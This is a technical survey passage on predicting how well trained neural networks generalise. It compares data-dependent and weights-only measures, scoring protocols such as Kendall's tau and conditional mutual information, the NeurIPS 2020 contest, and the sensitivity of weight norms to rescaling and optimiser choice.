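# Predicting how well a trained neural network generalises: measures that need data and measures computed from the weights alone

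## What is predicted, and what each predictor is allowed to see

Generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers on examples it was not trained on. The standard way to measure it is to hold back some labelled examples, train on the rest, and count the correct answers on the held-back examples. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to predict this count without running the test. Some of their methods use only the trained network's weights, for instance by measuring how large they are. In others, researchers also use the training data, and measure how fast the network's performance on those data falls as they remove or disturb parts of the network.

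### Accuracy and the gap

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which are arranged in matrices, layer by layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss. This loss is the average penalty over a training set of labelled examples, where the penalty grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. Before training, the designer sets the hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the size of the steps (the learning rate).

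A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. Its training accuracy T is the share of training examples it labels correctly. Its held-out accuracy H is the share it labels correctly in a held-out set, which contains labelled examples from the same source as the training examples but not used in training. The generalisation gap is g = T − H.

g = T − H

In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) set the rules for a public contest in predicting generalisation, which they measured as held-out error rate minus training error rate. Other papers use the term "generalization error" for different quantities. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, use it for the chance of a wrong answer on a new example, while Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, use it for the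 largest gap within a whole class of models.

Most complexity measures, numbers computed from a trained network that should rise with its gap, aim at g. People choosing a network usually care about H. For two networks the quantities are related by

H₁ − H₂ = (T₁ − T₂) − (g₁ − g₂)

If two networks fit their training data equally well, the one with the smaller gap between training and held-out accuracy has the higher held-out accuracy. Ranking by gap and ranking by held-out accuracy also agree whenever the training accuracies differ by less than the gaps do. When the training accuracies differ by more, the rankings can disagree. Suppose one network scores 99% in training and 90% on held-out data, and another scores 80% and 78%. A perfect predictor of the gap ranks the second network first because its gap is 2 points rather than 9, although it gets 12 more held-out answers wrong in every hundred.

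Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by training the contest's networks to nearly 100% training accuracy, or to a fixed value of the training loss. Networks of the same architecture still differed by up to 20 points in held-out accuracy. This approach is rarely possible with language models, because their training sets are too large to fit completely. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, trained 360 translation networks under varied settings and followed each one through training. Measures based on the size of the weights tracked the generalisation gap well but often ranked the networks in reverse order of translation quality.

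A network that has learned nothing is the extreme case, because it does equally badly on training and test data and so has a gap near zero. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, found something close to this on a protein task when they selected networks by a measure of internal activity on training examples. In the typical selected network, 99.8% of the internal units were dead and the predictions hardly varied from one protein to the next.

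### Four levels of access

Predictors differ in what their user has to supply.

| Level of access | What enters the calculation | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The trained weights and the architecture; for a few measures, the weights before training | All examples |
| Weights and training data | The weights, the training inputs and their labels | All held-out labels |
| Weights and unlabelled new inputs | The weights, new inputs, and the network's answers to them | The correct labels for those inputs |
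| Weights and labelled held-out data | The weights, held-out inputs and their labels | Nothing that the count needs |

Of the 28 measures that Yang and colleagues catalogued, 16 need no data. Two of those 16 compare the trained weights with the random initial weights, so they can be used on a published network only if its developer released the initial weights. A learned predictor, a second model that maps weights to accuracy, also belongs at the first level when someone applies it, but training it requires other networks with recorded held-out accuracies.

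A weights-only measure that predicts the gap is not enough to predict held-out performance, because the user must add T to the gap and cannot compute T without examples. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues preferred measures that predict held-out performance directly.

At the second level, T is available. Knowing T for two networks and which has the larger gap is not enough to determine which has the higher H. That requires the sizes of the gaps, and many measures give only an order. Contestants in Jiang and colleagues' competition worked at this level. Their code received a network and its training set of labelled images, and returned one number meant to be larger for a larger gap. The organisers scored the resulting order. They hid the training method, but contestants could read depth and width from the network.

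Predictors mostly use unlabelled new inputs when a network will meet data unlike its training data. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) predicts accuracy on an unlabelled test set from summary statistics of that set. Other methods use the network's predictions on such inputs. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested measures on deliberately degraded images. They left one of these prediction-based methods out of their comparison because it has a different "information budget" and estimates accuracy, whereas their measures rank gaps. A method that uses the new images has information about the degradation that is unavailable to any measure of the second level.

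### Two meanings of "data-independent"

Learning theorists and people who build predictors use "data-independent" to mean different things. In learning theory, it describes a bound, a theorem that gives an upper limit on the generalisation gap that holds with high probability. The bound is data-independent if this limit does not depend on the training sample, so that it holds, at the same value, for every distribution the data might come from.

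The classic example rests on the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes it as a measure of how far a model class can conform to an arbitrary labelling of a set of points. More exactly, it is the largest number V of points, in some arrangement, that members of the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d input numbers, V is d. Valle-Pérez and Louis give the bound for two-label problems: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every network in the class satisfies

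|true error − training error| ≤ C √((V + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where C is a fixed constant. The right-hand side mentions no particular network. Two networks of one architecture, trained on equally many examples, get the same ceiling however well or badly each turned out, and so the VC dimension cannot rank them.

A weights-only predictor is data-independent in that its user supplies no examples. But its value changes from one trained network to the next, and the weights it reads depend on the training data. So Valle-Pérez and Louis count bounds that depend on the particular network that training produces as "automatically data-dependent". Under their scheme, the size of a network's trained weights is data-dependent, while Yang and colleagues list it as needing no data.

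An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), did much to shift attention from model classes to individual trained networks. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with either the true training labels or random ones, and kept every other setting the same. An Inception network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both sets of labels. Its held-out accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. The gap between training and held-out accuracy grew from 14 points to 90 while the architecture, hyperparameters and training method stayed the same, so no measure built from those alone can account for the difference.

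The networks memorised the random labels. Theorists already knew that large networks could in principle represent arbitrary labellings, but many had hoped that ordinary training kept to a simpler subset of networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, if it had, the gap would have stayed small and training error on the random labels would have been high. The two Inception networks have the same architecture but different weights, so a measure that uses the weights might be able to tell them apart.

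### The validation set as the baseline

A held-out set used to choose between networks is usually called a validation set. Measuring accuracy on it means running the network once on m examples and counting the correct answers. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) explains that the result is right on average for any m. *Train, Validation, and Test Sets*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the standard error as σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single example. Each answer is either right or wrong, so at true accuracy p the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). At 90% accuracy that is 0.3, and the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 held-out examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

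Comparing two networks on the same 1,000 examples involves noise of similar size. Only examples that exactly one network gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If those make up 6% of the set and split about evenly between the networks, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.8 percentage points.

These figures are lower bounds. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) reports that the simple binomial formula behind them understates the errors found in experiments. The figures also assume that the held-out examples had no influence on the network, and choosing the best of many networks by validation score begins to violate that assumption.

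Any predictor meant to replace the validation set has to do better than validation does, or nearly as well with fewer resources. Nagarsekar and colleagues compared the two on biological data where the network's eventual use differs from its training, which should favour the replacement. In each repetition they trained 48 networks and used competing rules to choose one. On drug-molecule tasks their activity measure roughly matched validation. On one protein task the validation score was useless (its rank correlation with performance in use was −0.10), and adding the measure to it made the choice significantly worse. They recommend treating such measures as an auxiliary diagnostic until one beats validation at picking the network to deploy. That is the right test to ask for, although their networks were small and of one simple type, so the result may not hold for every measure or architecture.

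One reason to do without a validation set is that labels can be scarce. Eve and colleagues found that, among the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. Holding back 20% of 1,000 examples leaves a fifth less data for training and only 200 examples to measure accuracy, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points at 90% accuracy. Cross-validation reduces this problem by splitting the data many times, training again on each split, and averaging the scores. In Eve and colleagues' experiments on real data, using 20 splits reduced the noise as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have. However, that requires training 20 times, and the average describes the training procedure, so it doesn't help someone who has only one finished network.

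Someone who downloads a language model often cannot tell whether a given text is new to the model because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the training texts are web-scale and hard to obtain. Test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* that researchers who test many designs on one set almost inevitably fit their designs to it, and that a secret set needs constant and expensive renewal.

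The remaining reason applies even when held-out data is plentiful. Such data can always give an upper bound on the true error, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes validation as a measurement after the fact that explains little about why a training method generalises. A measure that tracked the generalisation gap across architectures, datasets and training settings would be a clue to the cause. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) suggests adding such a measure to the training loss as a penalty, which would push training towards networks that generalise better.

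## How predictors are scored, and how hyperparameters can mislead

To test a complexity measure, researchers train a set of networks with different hyperparameters, called a model collection, and record each network's generalisation gap. They compute the measure for every network and check whether networks with larger values also have larger gaps. The result depends heavily on which networks are in the collection, because a hyperparameter can raise or lower the measure and the gap together even when the two have no other connection.

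### Rank agreement and numerical fit

The most common score is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Two networks form an agreeing pair if the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and a disagreeing pair if it has the smaller gap. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Because the score depends only on order, it suits measures from theoretical bounds, whose values are often far too large to serve as estimates of the gap.

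Other predictors output an estimate of the gap or of held-out accuracy. The usual score for these is the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(estimate − true value)² / Σ(true value − mean true value)²

R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for guessing the mean every time. It has no lower limit, and as Mouton points out, a negative value means the estimates do worse than a constant guess.

### A good score that comes from depth alone

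Six hypothetical networks differ only in depth and in dropout rate, the share of internal units that training switches off at random in each step.

| Dropout rate | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | measure 1, gap 10 points | measure 6, gap 20 points |
| 0.25 | measure 2, gap 9 points | measure 7, gap 19 points |
| 0.5 | measure 3, gap 8 points | measure 8, gap 18 points |

Of the 15 pairs, the nine that match a shallow network with a deep one all agree, and the six that match networks of the same depth all disagree. Overall τ is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = +0.2, but within each depth it is −1. R² makes the measure look even better, at 0.79 for the best straight line through the six points. But anyone who used the measure to choose between two networks of the same depth would always pick the one with the larger gap.

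This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses within every group. Here, greater depth raises both the measure and the generalisation gap, so the pooled score mostly reflects depth.

### Holding hyperparameters fixed

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) proposed two scores to deal with this problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. The first, Ψ, is an averaged form of τ. For each hyperparameter, they group the networks that share all other settings, compute τ within each group, and average the results to get ψ. Ψ is the mean of ψ over all hyperparameters. In the example above, ψ is −1 for dropout and +1 for depth, so Ψ is 0.

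A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, but ordered networks of equal depth at random, would reach a respectable τ of 0.362 on the paper's collection of networks but a Ψ of only 0.11.

Their second score is the conditional mutual information score. It takes four steps.

1. Choose a set S of at most two hyperparameters, and group the networks that have the same values for everything in S.
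2. For each pair of networks within a group, record which has the larger measure (V_μ = +1 or −1) and which has the larger gap (V_g = +1 or −1).
3. Compute how much knowing V_μ reduces the uncertainty about V_g, and divide by the uncertainty that was there to begin with:

   Î(S) = I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

   where I is mutual information and H is entropy. The result lies between 0 (the measure does not help) and 1 (it settles the order of every pair).
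4. Repeat for every allowed S, including the empty set, and keep the smallest value.

Taking the minimum penalises a measure that only repeats the information in one or two hyperparameters. A measure that ordered three in four pairs correctly in every group would score about 0.19.

Mutual information does not depend on whether a measure ranks networks correctly or backwards, so a high score has to be read alongside the sign of τ or ψ. In the six-network example, the score once depth is known is 1, the maximum, although the measure ranks networks of equal depth exactly backwards. With S empty, the score is 0.03, because nine agreeing pairs out of 15 is little better than chance.

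### The 2019 study

For these scores, Jiang and colleagues trained networks that varied in seven hyperparameters: depth, width, dropout rate, learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per training step), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the optimiser (the rule for updating weights). Each took three values, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and they trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each combination. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for more than 10,000 networks in total. They tested more than 40 measures on these networks.

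They stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the loss alone would have predicted the gap. They also left out data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Networks trained that way generalise better but often cannot reach such a low loss, so a measure could do well just by detecting augmentation. The small differences in loss that remained still gave a τ of 0.15.

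To show what a good score looks like on this collection, they also scored the true gap after adding random noise to it.

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | τ | Ψ | Conditional mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| True gap plus noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
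| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |

Sharpness did best, with a positive ψ for all seven hyperparameters. It is large when a small disturbance of the weights raises training error to 10%. The path norm and gradient noise also did fairly well. The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every route from input to output, and gradient noise is the variation in the training signal from one batch of examples to the next.

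The spectral-norm bound uses the most that each layer can stretch its input. Surprisingly, networks with a larger bound generalised better in this collection, although theory suggests they should generalise worse. The sign of the correlation was the same for every hyperparameter. The bound still has a higher conditional mutual information score than the path norm, because the score does not depend on the direction of the correlation. Much of the bound's information was about depth, as its score fell from 0.22 with S empty to 0.08 with depth known.

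These were small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) classifying two sets of small pictures, a limit that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The worst case instead of the average

Ψ is still an average, and in the six-network example it was 0 because a perfect result for depth cancelled a perfectly wrong one for dropout. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) object to averaging on principle in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argue that if a measure expresses a theory of why networks generalise, the theory should hold throughout its intended range, and that a good average can hide complete failure in part of that range.

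They test each measure in "environments", each a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as depth 2 and depth 3. They train ten networks at each setting from different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs with one network from each setting. The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure is higher for one network but the generalisation gap is higher for the other. A measure's robust sign-error is its largest sign-error across environments. The average sign-error is roughly (1 − Ψ)/2.

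They trained 10,000 networks, varying learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), and evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one environment it gave the wrong order for every pair that counted.

One bad environment is enough to produce that result, so the maximum does not distinguish a measure that fails once from one that fails everywhere. The breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. Many failed to predict the effect of depth in most environments, although a few sharpness-type measures succeeded in some. When Dziugaite and colleagues looked only at SVHN, the path norm made no errors on depth. They traced another measure's depth failures on SVHN to ten environments that an average would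 not have identified, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and the smallest training set.

They also allowed for error in the measured gap, which arises because the test set is finite. They kept a pair only if a statistical bound gave at least even odds that the measured order was the true one. With their 10,000 test images, this required a difference of about two percentage points. This cautious filter left only 328 of the 4,000 environments in which width changed. Width hardly affected the gap in these networks, so the score for width would be mostly noise without the filter.

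The two studies agree that the path norm and sharpness do well on average and that spectral norms do badly. They disagree on depth, so a measure's score depends partly on the collection of networks used to test it. In the later study, no measure did much better than a coin flip, on average, at predicting the effect of depth on CIFAR-10, whereas several did well in the 2019 study. Dziugaite and colleagues note that most of the 2019 networks used dropout and theirs did not.

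### The 2020 contest

Few groups can train thousands of networks to test a measure. In the contest that Jiang and colleagues ran at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, entrants submitted code for a measure and the organisers evaluated it. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the contest's eight tasks contain 550 networks. The task numbering skips Task 3, which the organisers never released.

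| Task | Network family | Images | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | Released to entrants |
| 2 | Network-in-network | SVHN | Released to entrants |
| 4 | Fully convolutional, with batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | Public leaderboard |
| 5 | Fully convolutional, without it | CINIC-10 | Public leaderboard |
| 6 | Network-in-network | Oxford Flowers | Final ranking |
| 7 | Network-in-network with extra layers | Oxford Pets | Final ranking |
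| 8 | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST | Final ranking |
| 9 | Network-in-network | CIFAR-10, augmented | Final ranking |

The families are all convolutional. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs during training. Entries could use the training images as well as the network, but the networks fitted those images almost perfectly, so an entry could not do well by spotting poor fits.

Entries had to process each network in about five minutes on average, using a GPU. Those that took longer in the first phase scored zero. In the final phase, each team had one scored submission, which ran without a time limit if it had first finished the earlier tasks within the limit.

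The images came from public datasets, so an entry could have included a copy of the held-out images and measured accuracy directly. The rules banned entrants from submitting datasets for lookup, and the organisers cut off internet access while the code ran. They also limited teams to five submissions a day, to make it harder to work out the hidden gaps from repeated scores.

The ranking used only the conditional mutual information score, averaged over tasks. Papers usually multiply this score by 100. On that scale, the winning entry, which combined a clustering index with accuracy on blended training images, averages 21.43 over all eight tasks in Schiff and colleagues' comparison, but its scores on single tasks range from 0.00 on Task 1 to 43.99 on Task 6. The same objection to averaging therefore applies across tasks too, because someone with a new dataset and architecture has little idea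 which of those scores to expect.

### What conditioning can show about causes

The organisers chose this score to find measures that are "causally informative" about generalisation. The reasoning comes from the 2019 study, which distinguishes two ways a hyperparameter can link a measure to the gap. The hyperparameter may change the measure, which in turn changes the gap, or it may change both separately, with the measure having no effect on the gap. In the second case, if nothing else links the measure and the gap, their association should vanish among networks that share the hyperparameter's value. The same logic is used in a method for inferring causal graphs from data, which removes the link between two quantities if they become independent when some set of other quantities is held fixed.

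A score near zero means that, once the hyperparameters in some set S are known, the measure adds almost no information about the order of the gaps. In the six-network example, a measure equal to depth would score 0 once depth was fixed.

However, a measure that scores 0 may still play a causal part. The number of parameters scores exactly 0 in the 2019 study because depth and width determine it, so it never varies among networks of equal depth and width. It would still score 0 even if depth affected the generalisation gap only by changing the number of parameters.

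A positive score is less conclusive. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that three or more hyperparameters may together affect both the predictor and generalisation, and fixing two of them does not remove the effect of the rest. Fixing all of them doesn't help, because each group then contains only one hyperparameter setting and the score is zero. Other factors, such as the random seed or an unmeasured property of the network, may also affect both.

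The most direct test of a measure would be to change it and see whether the gap changes. Researchers usually cannot change a measure while keeping everything else fixed, but Dziugaite and colleagues describe a simple exception, the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its weight vector w fixes the direction of the boundary, and training selects the shortest w that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A short w is enough when the classes lie far apart, so its length can predict held-out error, and a valid bound on that error uses it. But multiplying w by ten after training changes neither the boundary nor any answer, so the length and the error are related only through the data and the training rule.

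A measure can predict generalisation well without causing it, as long as changes to the training procedure don't break the relationship. This may be enough for choosing between networks trained with a familiar procedure. A predictive relationship is a weaker basis for adding the measure to the training loss, because that changes the procedure.

### Later protocols

Nakai and colleagues set causes aside and test usefulness in three stages. They compute Ψ, then the sign-error for each hyperparameter separately, and finally the cost of using the measure to choose a network. The cost is the normalised regret:

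regret = (gap of chosen network − smallest gap available) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

The best choice gives 0 and the worst gives 1. The gap here is training accuracy minus accuracy on degraded images.

The stages can give different results. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance at ordering networks that differed in learning rate, but were much more reliable when weight decay differed. In the choice test, the average regret was 0.394 for random picks, 0.132 for the best sharpness measure, and 0.178 for validation accuracy on clean images. With only 26 sets of networks to choose from, the uncertainty ranges for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap widely. The target also favours the measures because it rewards small generalisation gaps, while validation is meant to find accurate networks.

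All of these rank scores also test only whether a measure moves in the right direction, not how far it moves. To address this, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ask developers to report three further checks: whether the measure stays steady when small changes to training leave test error almost the same, whether it stops drifting once the network fits its training data, and whether it is larger for harder datasets. A well-regarded sharpness-type bound failed the last check because it took nearly the same values on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' error rates on the three were far apart.

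For the first check, they also propose a score: how much a measure varies among networks with nearly equal test error, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. Parameter counts are almost perfectly stable by this score, but they ranked networks backwards in 2019, so stability alone doesn't indicate predictive power. Path norms, which were among the better performers in the ranking studies, are highly unstable.

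## The size of the weights: norms and their sensitivity to training choices

The simplest weights-only predictors are norms of a network's weight matrices, which measure how large the matrices are. Theorists have proved many upper bounds on the generalisation gap that decrease as a norm decreases. However, changing the optimiser can change some norms by a factor of more than 10,000 and leave held-out accuracy almost the same.

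### Four norms

The measures below start from the weight matrix W of each layer.

- The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding its square over all layers gives the sum of squares of all the weights.
- The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Bounds usually multiply the spectral norms of all the layers together.
- The distance from initialisation is ‖W − W⁰‖_F, where W⁰ is the random matrix from which training started.
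- The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output and combines the products over all routes. The ℓ1 version adds their absolute values. The ℓ2 version adds their squares and takes the square root.

A deep network has far too many routes to list, but one pass through the network is enough to compute the ℓ2 path norm. Jiang and colleagues square every weight, feed in an input of all ones, and add the outputs, which gives the square of the norm. Nakai and colleagues use "path norm" for a different quantity, the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, so a result for one "path norm" may not hold for another.

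### Why theory expects small norms to help

The argument rests on capacity, which *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) describes as the number of training examples needed to ensure that training error is close to true error. Capacity is also roughly the largest number of random labels that a class of networks can fit. The class of all networks with a given architecture has a very high capacity. Networks whose norm is below some limit form a smaller class, which can fit fewer random labels. A trained network with a small norm belongs to such a class, so fewer examples are enough to guarantee a small gap between the two errors.

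This reasoning was already standard for linear classifiers. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended it to networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) when the weighted sum of their inputs is z. They showed that limiting the sum of |w|^p over all weights can cap capacity regardless of the network's size, but only if p is at most 2, so the sum of squares is the limiting case. One such bound on capacity is proportional to the product of 4‖W‖_F² over the layers, so doubling every weight in a ten-layer network multiplies the bound by 4¹⁰, about a million.

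A bound of this kind sets only an upper limit on the gap. A small norm therefore guarantees a small gap if there are enough examples, but a network with a large norm may also have a small gap. Two networks can both satisfy the bound even when the one with the larger norm has the smaller gap.

Some norms can rise with a network's width even as test error falls. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks of different widths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but test error kept falling as they added more. Up to 128 units, the norms also fell after an adjustment for the scale of the outputs. Beyond that, the sum-of-squares measure and the ℓ1 path norm rose while test error kept falling, so choosing the network with the smallest norm would have ruled out wider networks that generalised better. The ℓ2 path norm looked more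 promising, but its capacity bound also contains a factor for width, and with that factor included it also failed to track test error.

Some of this growth comes from the random initialisation rather than from what the network learned. For a network with one hidden layer, the path norm is Σ|v_j|‖w_j‖, where w_j holds the weights entering hidden unit j and v_j is the weight leaving it. Under a common random initialisation, v_j has a typical size of 1/√m in a network with m hidden units, and the length of w_j does not depend on m. The sum is therefore proportional to √m before training begins. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) measures the path norm relative to the initial weights. In its experiments, this version is much smaller than the standard one and hardly grows with width, which leads to tighter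 bounds.

A tighter bound does not necessarily rank networks better. In the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, the Frobenius distance from initialisation had a Ψ of −0.341, so networks that had moved further from their initial weights tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Similarly, Valle-Pérez and Louis cite work by Nagarajan and Kolter in which common spectral-norm bounds rise as the training set grows, even though the measured error falls.

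### Different weights, same function

Multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by a positive number a also multiplies its output by a. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this property in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to change a network's weights without changing its function. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU layer by a and dividing the weights leaving it by a keeps every output of the network the same. This works for any positive a, so each network has infinitely many equivalents. They were challenging the theory that flat minima of the loss generalise better, but the same rescaling also changes the norms of the weights.

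The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Suppose an output above zero means "yes".

| w₁ | w₂ | Output for positive x | Sum of squares | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6x | 13 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6x | 400.09 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 60x | 904 | 60 |

The networks in the first two rows compute the same function, but the sum of squares rises from 13 to 400.09. The path norm stays at 6 because the only route contains both weights, so the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel. In the third row, the last layer of the original network is ten times larger. The network still gives the same answer to every input, but its path norm is 60.

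Products of layer norms also stay the same when one layer's weights are multiplied by a constant and another's are divided by it, but not when a single unit's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled this way. Suppose two inputs each connect to their own hidden unit with weight 1, and both hidden units have an outgoing weight of 1. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product of spectral norms from 1.4 to about 10. The ℓ1 path norm stays at 2, and this invariance is the main reason to prefer it to the other three.

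### Dividing by the margin

The scale of the outputs matters because ordinary training keeps increasing it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others, but never reaches zero. Once a network fits all its training examples, further training can therefore lower the loss just by enlarging the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the norm then mostly reflects when training stopped, and they call comparisons of raw norms between optimisers "meaningless".

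They correct for this by dividing by the output margin, which for one training example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. (Elsewhere, "margin" means a distance between inputs.) The smallest margin in the training set is sensitive to a few odd examples, so they use the 5th percentile, and Jiang and colleagues use the 10th. In the three networks above, a "yes" example at x = 0.5 has an output of 3 in the first two and 30 in the third. Dividing each path norm by this output gives 2 in all three cases.

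Dividing by the margin corrects for scale in norms that grow in proportion to the outputs, such as the path norm. It does not correct the sum of squares, which still differs thirtyfold between the first two networks. Computing the margin also requires the training examples and their labels, so the path norm divided by the margin is a measure that needs training data. Someone who has only the weights cannot tell whether a larger path norm comes from a more complicated function or from the same answers at a larger scale.

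### Small changes in training, large changes in the norm

Zhang and Louis ran their three checks mainly on the path norm, because many researchers regard it as the best norm-based measure. In their main experiment they trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. They used two common optimisers: SGD with momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight separately.

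| Optimiser and learning rate | Approximate path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | 10⁵ at the start | Falls fairly steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | 10⁻¹ | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ at the start | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

At the same learning rate, switching from SGD to Adam lowered the path norm by up to six orders of magnitude. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised the norm again. Test error was similar in all three cases, and dividing by the margin did not bring the curves together. Some of the decline with more data comes from the formula, which divides by the square root of the number of examples. This division accounts for a factor of about 22 between 100 and 50,000 examples, far less than four orders of magnitude, and does not affect comparisons between optimisers at the same training-set size.

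They offer linear regression as a possible explanation. When there are more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the training method determines which one it finds. In an earlier analysis, they studied the ℓ1 norm of the solution with the smallest ℓp norm, for p between 1 and 2. With more data, this ℓ1 norm keeps changing in one direction if p is above 1.5 but levels off if p is below 1.5. If optimisers for deep networks differ in a similar way, the path norm's trend depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

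#### Drift after the data are fitted

To check for drift, Zhang and Louis tracked the path norm after training accuracy reached 100%. Reaching that point took about 27 passes through the data with SGD and 114 with Adam, both at a learning rate of 0.01. With SGD, the path norm stayed near 500 and then slowly declined. With Adam, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after the network had fitted the data. Test error stayed on a similar scale.

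They suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the outputs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because growing outputs would raise the margin along with the path norm, and the ratio of the two also rose. They report in their appendix that the margin measure soon levelled off while the weights kept growing. Normalisation layers may explain the difference, because they rescale their inputs to a standard size, which lets the weights before them grow without changing the outputs or the margin.

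Training choices can change the size of a network's weights without changing the function it computes. Zhang and Louis prove this for networks whose outputs stay the same when all the weights are multiplied by one positive number. Training such a network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training it with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a weight decay adjusted to match. With the increasing rate, however, the weights after t steps are α⁻ᵗ times as large as with the fixed rate, for some α just below 1. If α = 0.9999, they are about 148 times as large after 50,000 steps. In an experiment on MNIST with a network of normalised layers, the increasing rate raised the path norm by many orders of magnitude, with or without division by the margin, while test error stayed near 10%.

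This is stronger evidence than the comparison of optimisers. SGD and Adam can find different functions, as the paper acknowledges, and one might expect a useful measure to reflect the difference. Here the theory guarantees that the function stays the same, so the change in the norm can't reflect a difference in generalisation.

#### Label noise and typical variation

Replacing some training labels with wrong ones raises test error, so a measure that predicts test error well should rise too. In tests with 10,000 clothing images, whether the path norm rose depended on the learning rate. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as the share of wrong labels increased. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. With Adam, the direction of change similarly reversed between learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001.

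These examples are extremes. To find the typical variation, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on two datasets with seven learning rates, both optimisers and two stopping rules, and compared pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point. The path norm typically differed by a factor of about 3 and the distance from initialisation by a factor of about 4. The product of spectral norms differed by a factor of about 10²⁸, because differences in dozens of layers multiply together. The architecture also mattered, with the path norm differing by a factor of only 1.3 for a small network on CIFAR-10 but nearly 5 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST.

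### Three measures compared

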